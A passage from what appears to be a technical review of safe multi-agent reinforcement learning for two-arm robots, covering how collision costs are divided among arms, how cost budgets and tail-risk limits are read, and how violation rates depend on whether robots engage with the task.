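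$$\nabla_i J = \lambda\nabla_i C \quad\text{for every } i,$$

while agents trained with LiRA settle where

$$\nabla_i J = N\lambda\rho_i\nabla_i C.$$

The two conditions match when $\rho_i = 1/N$, so equal shares are already right for a team with a common reward, at least in this idealised case.

SafeDiSTL's results on the pushing task do not contradict this. Its agents share a reward too, but the unequal charges help them find a good policy with limited training, without changing which policy is best. However, the divided charges may push learning in a slightly wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues note that preserving the total cost does not make the policy updates unbiased estimates of those for the original team cost.

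### An arm struck while standing still

The word "responsibility" is often used for three different things, which are causing a violation, being able to prevent it, and being charged for it. A simple accident illustrates the difference. The right arm holds a cup and does not move. The left arm swings across the table and hits it.

Under a common legal test, a person's act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Both arms are causes of the collision under this test, although the left arm seems to be the cause, unless someone specifies what each arm should have been doing. The collision would not have happened if the left arm had stayed where it was, or if the right arm had moved away.

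If keeping still is the reference for both arms, the left arm's change accounts for the whole cost and the right arm made no change. The coupling is zero, because the single effects of 1 and 0 add up to the joint effect of 1. Suppose instead that the task's schedule requires the right arm to leave the area by step 100 and the left arm to enter at step 101. If the right arm stalls and the left arm enters on time, the collision looks the same, but the right arm is the one that deviated from the schedule. The designer has to supply a rule about where each arm should be, because the simulated physics doesn't determine which reference to use.

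Another possible test comes from methods for dividing rewards. Zheng and colleagues describe a technique that compares an agent's actual action with an average over the actions it could have taken, weighted by how often it takes each, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. Suppose the technique is applied to cost, and a left arm hits its partner, at a cost of 1, whenever it swings. If the arm swings 10% of the time, the average cost is 0.1 and the contribution of a swing is 0.9. If it swings 90% of the time, the contribution is only 0.1. Comparing an action with the policy's usual behaviour makes sense as a signal for improving the policy, but as a measure of blame it would excuse an arm that is habitually reckless.

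Whether the right arm could have prevented the collision depends on what it observes and how fast it can move. If the left arm approaches at 1 m/s and the right arm detects it 30 cm away, the right arm has 0.3 seconds to react. Moving 10 cm out of the way from rest at 2 m/s² takes about 0.32 seconds, which is slightly too long. Detecting the left arm at 40 cm would leave enough time. In Safety-Gymnasium's hand-over task, neither hand observes the other's joints, so a hand might not detect the approach at all.

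Agents may also be able to prevent an accident together when none of them can do so alone. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) proves that its training procedure reaches a set of policies in which no agent can improve the team's safety by changing only its own policy. The team might still be safer if several agents changed their policies together. For example, two arms carrying a full tray towards a shelf might both need to lower it to avoid a collision. If only one arm lowered its end, the tray would spill, so each arm's best response to the other is to continue as before. If a benchmark charged an arm only when that arm could have avoided the collision alone, it would charge neither.

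Existing schemes differ in how they charge the struck arm. A team cost records the collision without charging either arm separately. Copying the cost to both arms charges each of them 1. SafeDiSTL would probably charge them about equally if they responded equally to their commands, because moving either arm by a centimetre changes the overlap by the same amount. LiRA's shares are the same in every state, so its charge would not depend on which arm was moving. LiRA could charge the right arm most of the penalty for being hit if that arm usually had less to lose by giving way.

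Charging the struck arm can still be sensible during training. A penalty may teach it to keep its distance or dodge, which would make the pair safer if the left arm sometimes malfunctions. The penalty may also teach it to stay out of the shared area and abandon the task. Without a charge, the safety cost gives the arm no reason to learn either behaviour. Whether to charge it depends on what the designer wants it to learn, and the decision does not have to match a judgement about fault.

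"Responsibility" also has a different meaning in work described by Cao and colleagues, which infers it from demonstrations by estimating how much each agent deviates from its course to keep an interaction safe. An arm that always dodges would have high responsibility on this measure, even if it has never caused a collision. If a benchmark published a responsibility score without defining it, readers could therefore take it to mean the opposite of what was intended.

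For evaluation, the most defensible approach is to record one violation for the team, along with the pair involved, the time step and each arm's velocity just before contact. If the left arm moved into the right arm, the velocities would show it. But they would look the same if the right arm had stalled in the left arm's scheduled path, so a benchmark that assigns fault also has to publish its right-of-way rule.

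## Cost budgets and what an average leaves out

A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost per episode is at or below the budget. For the two-arm peg task, Gu and colleagues set the budget at 30, with episodes of 2,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. For walking and running robots in the same paper, they set budgets from 0.2 to 10. They do not derive any of these budgets from how much harm a robot could tolerate.

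### Two readings of a budget of 30

If 30 is a limit on the plain total, the peg may be past its permitted depth for an average of 30 steps per episode, or 1.5% of the time. But the constraint in the constrained Markov game is discounted, so a violation at step $t$ adds only $0.99^t$. A policy that breaks the rule at every step from step 500 to the end has a discounted total of

$$\sum_{t=500}^{1999} 0.99^t = 0.99^{500}\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{1500}}{1-0.99}\approx 0.66.$$

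It passes easily despite 1,500 violation steps. Violations after the first 120 steps can't use up the budget on their own, because breaking the rule at all 1,880 remaining steps adds only 29.9. A policy that breaks the rule at each of the first 36 steps and never again has a total of 30.4 and fails.

This weighting suits the peg task badly because the peg can go too deep only after the arms have brought it to the hole. If that takes more than 120 steps, nothing the arms do there can push the discounted cost over the budget. Discounting is mathematically useful because it keeps an infinite sum finite, but it gives less weight to a peg that snaps at step 1,500 than to one that snaps at step 5, even though the damage is the same.

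Converting the budget only partly helps. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) treat the discounted threshold in *WCSAC*, a single-agent method, as an approximation of a real-world one. A simple conversion assumes that violations are spread evenly over the episode. The largest possible discounted total is about 100, compared with a plain total of 2,000, so a plain budget of 30 becomes a discounted budget of 1.5. This is much stricter, but the policy with 1,500 late violation steps still passes, with a discounted total of 0.66. A limit on the average cost per step, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists as an alternative to the discounted sum, counts early and late violations equally. Under such a limit, the plain budget of 30 becomes 0.015 per step.

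### What the algorithm compares with the budget

The published pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian follows neither reading. It uses a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the discounted cost still to come from any given state. The algorithm averages these estimates over all the states visited and subtracts the budget. A violation at step $k$ raises the estimate for that state and for the states before it, so if the critic is accurate, the violation adds

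$$\frac{1}{2000}\sum_{t=0}^{k}0.99^{\,k-t}=\frac{1-0.99^{\,k+1}}{20}$$

to the average. This is 0.0005 for a violation at the first step and nearly 0.05 for a late one. A budget of 30 therefore allows about 600 late violation steps.

| Steps at which the rule is broken | Plain total | Discounted total from the start | Average over visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 36 | 36 | 30.4 | 0.3 |
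| Every fifth step | 400 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Every step from 500 on | 1,500 | 0.66 | 75 |

All three patterns exceed a plain budget of 30, but the discounted formula rejects only the first and the pseudocode rejects only the last. Released code can differ from pseudocode, so a researcher should check what a particular version enforces by running it on these patterns and printing the number it compares with 30.

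The published curves also leave unclear whether cost is a plain total or discounted, since the caption to the peg results labels the plotted quantity only "cost". A value near zero means almost no violations if the cost is a plain total, but there could have been 1,500 if it is discounted.

Later papers are clearer about what they report, but they still don't report the quantity their formal constraint limits. Patel and Truong define the constraint on discounted cost but report undiscounted totals. Ji and colleagues also define a discounted constraint, then compare the cost per episode with a limit of 25. The mismatch is fairly harmless when both budgets are the same number and policies meet the undiscounted one, because each discount weight is at most 1 and those policies therefore meet the discounted budget too. But a policy trained to meet the discounted budget could far exceed the undiscounted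 one.

### How MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian use the budget

Both algorithms alternate between running the current policies and improving them. In MACPO, the agents update one after another in random order, and each update takes account of those before it. For each agent, the algorithm predicts how a small change of policy would affect the team's reward and that agent's own cost. It then looks for the change that raises reward most while satisfying

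$$\text{current expected cost} + \text{predicted change in cost} \le \text{budget}.$$

The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. If the budget is 30 and the current cost is 28, the algorithm can accept an update that is predicted to raise the cost by up to 2. If the current cost is 34, the update must be predicted to lower it by at least 4. If the update it finds is not feasible, the algorithm takes a recovery step that reduces cost without regard to reward.

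MAPPO-Lagrangian instead uses a penalty weight that it adjusts during training. Gu and colleagues call MACPO's restrictions hard and this approach soft. The soft approach is easier to program and needs less computation, but the weight responds only after the cost exceeds the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as remedies applied after a violation and warns that they may oscillate and overshoot.

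### What MACPO's theorem guarantees

Gu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of MACPO, the expected reward never falls from one joint policy to the next and every agent's expected cost stays within its budget. This guarantee, like the constraint, applies only to averages, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget.

The proof also requires a safe initial policy, because its limit on the size of each update is guaranteed to be zero or more only if the current policy is within budget. Gu and colleagues allow unsafe initial policies and used them in their experiments, so the theorem does not cover the first part of training. It also does not guarantee that a policy that starts over budget will get below it.

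The practical algorithm departs from the idealised one in several other ways. It estimates the effects of actions from samples, approximates reward and cost by straight lines, and limits the average change in policy across states, where the theorem limits the largest change in any state. The size of the updates shows how much this matters. In the theorem, the upper bound on an agent's new cost includes the term

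$$\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the agents' policies have moved and $A_{\max}$ is the largest effect that a single action can have on the agent's expected discounted cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is $39{,}600\,A_{\max}$. For the Robosuite tasks, Gu and colleagues let each agent's policy move by up to 0.001 per update. If $A_{\max}$ is 1, one such update can add 39.6 to the bound, which is more than the whole budget. To keep the term below 2, the update would have to be about 20 times smaller.

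A similar formula for a related single-agent method is even looser. According to *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, a page in the documentation of the OmniSafe software library, one update of size $\delta$ from a safe policy can exceed the budget by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected effect of the new policy's actions on cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.001$ and $\epsilon=1$, the permitted excess is about 443. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every possible total is within the limit at these settings.

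These are worst cases, and real overshoots are probably much smaller. The theory gives a reason to expect the method to work, but it does not guarantee that the trained policies will meet their constraints. On their code page, Gu and colleagues state that both algorithms are guaranteed to satisfy the constraints at every iteration. That is true of the idealised procedure on which the algorithms are based, but experiments are needed to show how well the practical versions stay within a budget.

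### Results against the budget

In the original peg experiment of 2021, with five random seeds, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both reduced the cost almost to zero, while three algorithms that ignore cost (MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO) violated the safety rule heavily. The result was early evidence that several agents could learn to control two arms under a safety cost, but is now mainly of historical interest.

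The experiment was also a weak test of budgets, because it doesn't show that either algorithm can hold a policy's cost at a chosen limit. If breaking the rule earned extra reward, an algorithm that used its full budget would finish with a cost near 30. Costs near zero suggest either that the depth rule hardly conflicts with the task or that both algorithms restrict the policy more than the budget requires.

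The speed-limit tasks of Ji and colleagues are a better test because moving faster earns more reward. MACPO exceeded its budget on four of the seven tasks, by 3% to 30%. MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget on all seven and used at most 2% of it on six. MACPO, which has a hard constraint, therefore kept to the limit less reliably than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which has a soft penalty. These tasks involve no manipulation, but they are good evidence that MACPO's theorem should not be read as a description of its results.

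The smallest excess is 3%, a cost of 25.75 against a limit of 25. Less than one violation step per episode changes the verdict from safe to unsafe, and a difference that small could easily come from the choice of test episodes. If a paper reports only the verdict, readers can't tell how close the result was to the limit.

The verdict also depends on which version of a policy the researchers test. Patel and Truong report a "feasible return", the best average reward among the saved versions of a policy that met the budget. On speed-limit tasks, MAPPO had a mean feasible return of 866, although its mean final cost was 525. The feasible return must come from versions saved before the robots had learned to increase their reward by breaking the limit. It is a fair measure for someone who would stop training at that point, but a misleading description of the final policy.

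### One set of episodes under different limits

Suppose that a researcher tests a policy on the peg task 100 times and records plain totals. In 90 episodes the cost is 0, in eight it is 50, and in two the peg jams past its permitted depth for 1,000 steps. The average is

$$\frac{90\times 0+8\times 50+2\times 1000}{100}=24,$$

so the policy meets a budget of 30. The jams do not affect the verdict, because 90 clean episodes offset them.

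Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a limit on the worst episodes. It is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}q(u)\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes does not exceed. With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average. With $\alpha=0.1$ it is the average of the ten worst episodes here, or 240.

| Limit | Result | Verdict |
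|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 30 | 24 | safe |
| Cost of at most 30 in at least 90% of episodes | 90% | safe |
| Average cost of at most 30 in the worst 10% of episodes | 240 | unsafe |
| No violation at any step | 10 episodes with a violation | unsafe |

The second row is a probabilistic constraint, another of the forms in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It limits how often an episode goes over budget but not by how much, so the result would be the same if each jam lasted 31 steps. CVaR accounts for the size of the excess. In this example, the policy would pass a CVaR limit of 30 only if $\alpha$ were at least 0.8, and most of the episodes counted as "worst" would then be clean.

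Yang and colleagues give an extreme example of a policy that meets its budget on average but exceeds it in most episodes. A robot has two chances to move, and each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. If the robot moves with probability 0.9 each time, its expected cost is 1.8, which is within the budget of 1.95. But in 81% of episodes it moves both times, at a cost of 2. The example is somewhat artificial because the excess is only 0.05. An episode cost of 1,000 against a budget of 30 is a more serious problem, even if it occurs in only 2% of episodes.

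Training to a CVaR limit requires estimating the distribution of costs. The WCSAC algorithm assumes that this distribution is a bell curve, described by its mean and variance. The invented peg results have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of about 140. A bell curve with those values puts the average of the worst 10% at about 270, reasonably close to the true 240, but it puts the average of the worst 1% at about 397, when the true figure is 1,000. The approximation is therefore least accurate for rare disasters, which are the main reason to use a tail limit.

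In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues extend the approach to several agents with an algorithm called WCMASAC. They argue that MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian control the average rate of violations but cannot model the tail of the cost distribution. WCMASAC's critic estimates this distribution at a series of points, without assuming that it follows a bell curve.

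The theory has a different weakness for cooperating arms. It assumes that the team's risk is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. The full tray that two arms must lift together breaks this assumption, because the effect of one arm's action depends on what the other arm does. The algorithm may still work on such a task, but the proof does not apply.

A tail limit also permits regular violations. If a policy has exactly 30 violation steps in every episode, its average and its CVaR at every $\alpha$ are both 30, so it meets both limits and only a ban on all violations would reject it.

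A rule that forbids all violations is the same as a budget of zero. Costs cannot be negative, so their expected total can be zero only if violations have zero probability. Neither discounting nor the choice between summing and averaging over agents then affects whether a policy meets the budget. However, algorithms for this problem differ from those for budgets above zero. For constraints that must hold in every state, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* trains two policies for each agent, one for the task and one for safety. It also trains networks that estimate how safe the next state would be if all the agents switched to their safety policies.

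The main objection to a zero budget is that it can make the task impossible. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a bound of zero may lead to very poor reward. Allowing some violations is also reasonable for rules that are only safety margins, such as the 10-degree limit on the forefinger.

The right limit, like the right counting unit, depends on how harm accumulates. A limit on the average suits wear that adds up across episodes, while a tail limit is better for a motor that one long jam can burn out. If one violation can shatter a glass, a designer should set the budget at zero or state how many broken glasses are acceptable.

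### Four algorithms on a two-hand task

Zhu and colleagues tested MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, WCMASAC and a fourth algorithm, HASAC-Lag, on an Isaac Gym task in which six agents control two Shadow Hands that reorient an object. HASAC-Lag also adjusts a penalty on expected cost, but it rewards agents for varying their actions so that they explore more. The table gives average totals per episode from runs in which the agents' observations were not disturbed.

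| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 66.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 26.9 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 7.2 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7 | 0.0 |

MACPO had both the highest cost and the lowest reward, so it would not come out ahead under any budget. HASAC-Lag, with a cost of 26.9, would pass under a budget of 30 but fail under one of 25. The costs are also summed over six agents, so if the simulator counts each violation once for every agent, MACPO's 66.1 corresponds to only about 11 violation steps.

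These results do not show an advantage for the tail limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian constrains only the expected cost, but its average rounds to 0.0, so very few episodes can have had a high cost. One episode in 100 could have had a cost of 4, for example, but not 1,000. WCMASAC earned about 2% more reward at a higher cost, and its average of 7.2 could come from many mild episodes or a few severe ones. Testing whether WCMASAC does what it was designed to do would require comparing the costs of the worst episodes.

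Zhu and colleagues then added small errors to some agents' observations. Errors chosen to cause harm raised the cost for all four algorithms, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, while the reward often stayed the same or rose. Random errors of the same size left MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost at zero. Ordinary sensor noise may therefore raise the cost much less than these worst-case errors.

A policy found safe with perfect observations has been shown to be safe only when its sensors are accurate. Physical hands measure joint angles and object positions with some error, so a policy that stays just inside a limit in simulation may cross it when a reading is slightly wrong. Operators could not rely on a drop in reward as a warning, because the hands may still turn the object successfully. A benchmark can test for this by rerunning the same policy with several levels of observation error, including none, and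 reporting the cost at each.

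## Violation rates when robots do little or fail the task

A robot that never moves breaks almost none of the rules described so far. In the hand-over task, a hand that keeps its forefinger centred and lets the object fall has a cost of zero. A low violation rate can therefore mean that a policy does the task carefully, or that it does little or fails. The reward would show the hand's failure, but separate averages of reward and cost do not show whether violations happened in episodes where the robot was trying to do the task.

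The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In the pushing task used to test SafeDiSTL, one of the versions that split the cost equally avoided violations in most episodes but rarely reached the goal. The most detailed remedies come from single-arm benchmarks, and applying them to two arms requires some new definitions.

### Counting only the episodes in which a robot engages

Peng and colleagues treat a robot as engaged once any part of its arm touches an object that matters for the task. They count violations only from that point, so the overall violation rate is a product of two rates:

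$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\Pr(\text{engaged})\times\Pr(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged}).$$

The tested policies were SmolVLA and Physical Intelligence's $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$. All three turn camera images and a written instruction into arm commands. Each policy ran 600 simulated episodes as released and another 600 after further training (fine-tuning) on 40 safe, successful demonstrations per task.

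| Policy | Engaged | Violations among engaged episodes | Violations among all episodes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, as released | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% | 1.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% | 31.8% |
| $\pi_0$, as released | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| $\pi_0$, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 32.0% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
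| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 9.5% |

Before fine-tuning, $\pi_{0.5}$ engaged 41% of the time and broke a rule in 54% of those cases, so its overall violation rate was about 22%. After fine-tuning, it engaged 84% of the time and broke a rule in 21% of those cases, an overall rate of about 18%. The overall rate fell by less than a quarter because the policy engaged twice as often, which cancelled most of the gain from breaking fewer rules once it engaged.

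SmolVLA's overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, although its rate among engaged episodes fell. If it had still engaged in only 33% of episodes, its overall rate would have been about 14% at the new engaged rate. Of the six entries, $\pi_0$ and SmolVLA as released have the lowest overall rates, but together they completed only four tasks in 1,200 episodes. The fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ has the lowest engaged rate.

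The engaged rate can also mislead because it depends on which tasks a policy engages with. No policy broke a rule in any of the simulated Clutter tasks, where the robot retrieves an object from among other tableware. These tasks made up 33 of SmolVLA's 198 engaged episodes before fine-tuning and 144 of 532 afterwards, and the extra violation-free episodes lowered its engaged rate. Weighting each family's engaged rate by its number of tasks removes this effect. SmolVLA's rate is then 40.5% before fine-tuning and 40.6% after, so it did not improve on a fixed mix of tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$ still improves with the same weighting, from 45.7% to 20.9%.

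Engagement also affects comparisons between test conditions. When Peng and colleagues moved the objects in the Jar tasks, the share of engaged episodes in which the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ violated a rule rose from 39% to 67%. The total number of episodes with a violation still fell slightly, from 30 of 78 to 27 of 78, because the number of engaged episodes fell from 77 to 40.

Touching an object is a weak test of engagement, however, because an arm that brushes the jar with its elbow and then freezes counts as engaged and safe. Of the 397 engaged episodes in which the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ broke no rule in the original conditions, 218 ended with the task incomplete. Some of these may have been careful attempts that ran out of time, and others may have involved little more than a touch.

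### Counting violations per opportunity

Huang and colleagues instead divide by the number of events that make a rule applicable, which they call triggered events. For example, each grasp triggers the stable-grasp rule. If there are $N$ such events, $V$ violations and $U$ time steps in violation, the two measures are

$$\frac{V}{N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{U}{N}.$$

A robot that grasps 40 times and has 4 slips lasting 60 steps in total has 0.1 violations and 1.5 steps in violation per grasp. A robot that never grasps anything has no score on this rule, because $N$ is zero. One event can lead to several violations, so the number of violations per event can exceed 1 and is not a probability. For the rule against touching clean items after raw food, it was between 1.15 and 1.96.

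Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on LIBERO's 40 tasks and five of those policies on 50 RoboCasa tasks, with 50 episodes per task. Failed episodes had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones. On the RoboCasa tasks, violations per event also rose with task length, from about 0.03 for the simplest tasks to 0.075 for the longest.

Success and safety were less consistently related. On LIBERO, policies that succeeded more often had fewer violations per event, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa, they tended to have more, with a correlation of +0.66, but five policies are too few to distinguish a correlation of this size from chance. The RoboCasa result is therefore only weak evidence that capability makes policies more dangerous, though it is a good reason not to assume that a more capable policy is safer.

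A comparison of three ways of training NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy is more informative because the model and test tasks stayed the same. The success rate rose from 17.8% with the least effective training to 54.7% with the most effective, while violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The number of violations fell by 26%, but so did the number of triggered events. The better-trained policy therefore broke fewer rules because it met fewer risky situations, and it was about as likely to commit a violation in each one.

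Better training lowered exposure here but raised it for the policies Peng and colleagues tested. The two results are compatible because engagement counts an episode once, whereas triggered events include every retry. Huang and colleagues found that, on tasks of similar complexity, failed episodes triggered more events than successful ones but involved fewer different rules. The failing robots repeated actions, such as grasping the same object.

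Dividing violations by the number of events, such as grasps, can make a robot look safer than it is. Suppose one robot needs one grasp per episode and drops an object once in ten episodes, while another needs ten grasps per episode and drops an object once in every episode. Both have 0.1 violations per grasp, but the second drops ten times as many objects per episode.

The collision rule has a more basic problem, which is that Huang and colleagues list its triggering event as sustained disallowed contact, the same thing the rule forbids. That would make every rate 1, but the highest rate they report for any policy is 0.128. The denominator presumably also includes shorter contacts, since the rule allows contact for up to 20 steps, or one second. In that case, a robot with 2 disallowed contacts, one of them too long, has a rate of 0.5, while a robot with 20 such contacts, two of them too long,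 has a rate of 0.1. The second robot appears five times as safe even though it had more short and long contacts, and a robot that avoids all contact gets no credit for doing so.

Huang and colleagues also report coverage to detect policies that do little. Coverage is the share of the rules triggered in a task's demonstrations that the policy also triggers. If the demonstrations trigger eight rules and the policy triggers two of them, its coverage is 25%, and its safety score is based on a small part of the task. Coverage is a stricter test than a first touch because a robot has to progress through the task to increase its coverage.

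Dividing by events did not change the ranking of the policies on either benchmark, probably because none of them was nearly inactive. The released policies in the table above, by contrast, often touched nothing.

### The four outcomes of an episode

Combining success with safety gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Peng and colleagues found that their fine-tuned policies broke a rule in 6% to 21% of successes. This range depends heavily on the Clutter tasks, which accounted for most of the successes and none of the violations in their counts.

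| Fine-tuned policy | Unsafe share of all successes | Unsafe share without Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12 of 191 (6%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| $\pi_0$ | 30 of 192 (16%) | 30 of 58 (52%) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 25 of 118 (21%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| SmolVLA | 12 of 57 (21%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Outside Clutter, three of the four policies broke a rule in most of their successful episodes. There were few such episodes, especially for SmolVLA, but the pooled range makes violations on these tasks look much less common.

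Unsafe-success rates can also cause confusion because they may be a share of all episodes or of successes. Fan and colleagues report both. The percentages below, for two policies on RoboCasa tasks, come from their published rates.

| Outcome | GigaWorld-Policy | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 23.1% | 44.2% |
| Unsafe success | 20.0% | 37.7% |
| Safe failure | 28.9% | 5.9% |
| Unsafe failure | 28.0% | 12.2% |

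Unsafe successes made up almost twice as large a share of all episodes for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as for the other policy, but only because it succeeded almost twice as often. Among successes, 46% were unsafe for both policies. Their overall violation rates were also close, at 48.0% and 49.9%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also completed nearly twice as many tasks without breaking a rule, but none of these three rates shows this.

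Splitting failures into safe and unsafe ones shows whether a weak policy is cautious or merely incompetent, since a low success rate is not itself a sign of caution. Across 18,000 episodes, Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. Lyu and colleagues, who use a two-arm simulator, similarly report that weaker models fail more dangerously, not more conservatively.

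Lyu and colleagues also combine success and safety in a single score. A safe success counts as $e^{-\bar c}$, where $\bar c$ is the average cost per step, and every other episode counts as zero. For example, a safe success with an average cost of 0.1 scores about 0.90. This prevents an idle robot from scoring well, but gives it the same zero as a robot that breaks everything on the table. The score is useful for ranking policies that mostly succeed, but it cannot replace the four outcomes when failures are common.

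### Whether a team is engaged when one arm idles

Peng and colleagues define engagement for one arm. A two-arm team could count as engaged when at least one arm touches a task object, or only once both have. The definitions compared below are possible extensions of the one-arm definition, not established practice.

Suppose two teams each attempt 100 episodes of a task in which one arm holds the lid of a box open while the other puts a cube inside.

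| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which at least one arm engages | 90 | 60 |
| Episodes in which both arms engage | 30 | 60 |
| Violating episodes | 18 | 15 |
| Violating episodes in which both arms engage | 15 | 15 |
| Violation rate if one engaged arm is enough | 20% | 25% |
| Violation rate if both arms must engage | 50% | 25% |

Team A is safer under the first definition and Team B under the second. Team A often leaves one arm idle, and in those 60 episodes it breaks a rule only three times, partly because an idle arm is easy to avoid. When it uses both arms, it breaks a rule half the time. The second definition is more informative about cooperation because neither team can finish this task with one arm.

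Counting only episodes in which both arms engage can also hide violations. If the first arm drops the object in a handover before the second has touched it, the second arm can't engage, and the episode is excluded because of the violation. Reporting one-arm and two-arm episodes separately avoids this. Team A's rates would be 5% and 50%, and Team B's only rate would be 25%.

The right definition also depends on the task. *DuoBench* (2026), a two-arm benchmark with simulated and physical versions, divides tasks into four categories: one arm supports the other's work, both arms handle the same object, one arm passes an object to the other, or each arm does an independent job. The first three categories need both arms. In the fourth, one arm may have nothing to do, so a rule requiring both arms to engage would discard valid episodes.

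Besides contact, movement can be a sign of engagement. *BiCoord* (2026), another two-arm benchmark, counts an arm as active if it is moving or grasping something. This correctly includes an arm that holds a lid still, but it also includes one that waves about in empty space. For some roles, *Coordi-pi* (2026) scores each hand's share of the task-relevant contacts during an operation. An arm that touched the box once and then did nothing would have a low share. Both papers use these measures to study coordination, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the team is safe.

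However engagement is defined, counting violations only after it begins works poorly for collisions between arms. Two arms can hit each other on the way to the box, before either has touched a task object, and the single-arm rule would not count that collision against the policy. A two-arm benchmark should count such collisions from the first time step and use engagement only to sort the episodes.

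### Who is exposed when one arm holds and the other inserts

The per-event measure needs a similar choice. Suppose a team makes 50 insertions into the box, and the inserting arm hits the arm holding the lid during 5 of them. If each insertion is one event for the team, the rate is 0.1 collisions per event.

Separate rates for each arm are harder to define. If the event is "this arm starts an insertion", the inserting arm has 50 events and the holding arm has none, so the holding arm's rate is undefined even though it has been hit five times. If both arms count as exposed during every insertion, there are 100 exposures. The rate is 0.05 if the benchmark counts each collision once, or 0.1 if it counts each collision once per arm. The benchmark therefore needs to use the same convention for counting collisions and exposures.

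It is simplest to count a violation of a joint constraint as a team event, because the danger exists only while one arm inserts and the other holds. The log can still record each arm's role. If the left arm holds in 40 insertions and the right arm in 10, a researcher can compare collision rates between the two arrangements without deciding which arm was at fault.

The violation rate still depends on which events count as opportunities. If every approach to within 10 cm counted as an opportunity for collision, a team could lower its rate by needlessly bringing its arms close together and then separating them. The number of events that the task requires, such as one insertion per cube, is harder to inflate. Repeated attempts at the same insertion should count as one opportunity, with the number of attempts reported separately.

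### When holding back is the right choice

Measuring the violation rate only over episodes in which the robots engage can hide good judgement. Suppose that in 50 of 100 episodes one arm has failed, so nothing its partner does can complete the task. One policy has the working arm try anyway, while another has it wait. If every attempt carries a 10% chance of a violation, the expected numbers of violating episodes are 10 and 5. Both policies have an engaged rate of 10%, and both can succeed equally often in the other 50 episodes. The engaged rate does not reflect the five expected violations that the second policy avoids by waiting.

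The overall rate does show the difference (10% against 5%), so it makes sense to report both the overall and engaged rates, along with the success rate. This requires no extra data, because the overall rate is the engagement rate times the engaged rate. Readers can then see that the second policy broke fewer rules without succeeding less often. An inactive policy would also have a low overall rate, but it would have few successes.

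There is little evidence that the released policies engaged less often because a task was risky. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ engaged in only 18% of Clutter episodes, where no policy broke a rule. It engaged in 82% of Jar episodes and broke a rule in 69% of the ones it engaged in. SmolVLA's pattern was similar. $\pi_0$ engaged in 87% of Clutter episodes but only 11% of the riskier Cabinet episodes. This looks more like caution, but the policy may simply have failed to reach the objects in the Cabinet scenes.

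Telling a policy to be careful also did little to reduce violations. In an exploratory test, Huang and colleagues gave a fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.5 a short instruction to put safety before success and to stop if necessary. Success fell from 43.9% to 26.4%, but the share of episodes with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 69.4%. A longer list of safety rules cut success to 6.9% and violations to 65.1%. If the policy had learned to stop when it was about to break a rule, violations should have fallen much more. The prompts seem mainly to have disrupted its ability to do the task.

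A two-arm benchmark could directly test whether a policy waits only when necessary by using pairs of episodes that start the same way. In one, the partner arm works normally, and in the other, it stalls in the shared area. A policy that waits only when necessary would act in the first and wait in the second, while an inactive policy would do little in either.

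## Checking the violation counter inside the simulator

Violation rates are useful only if the monitor that counts violations works. It may flag contacts the task requires, which makes careful robots look dangerous, or never go off, which makes every robot look safe. Researchers can find many such faults using only the simulator. Most published checks come from single-arm benchmarks, but they would also work for two arms.

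### Whether a safe success is possible

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated Franka arm on 97 tasks. In 27, the hazard is present at the start, such as a bottle resting on the can that the robot has to move. In 40, it arises during the motion, and in 30 it lies in what the robot leaves behind, such as an orange that rolls off its plate. The benchmark includes a task only if the robot can complete it without a violation and if a direct but unsafe way of completing it sets off the monitor.

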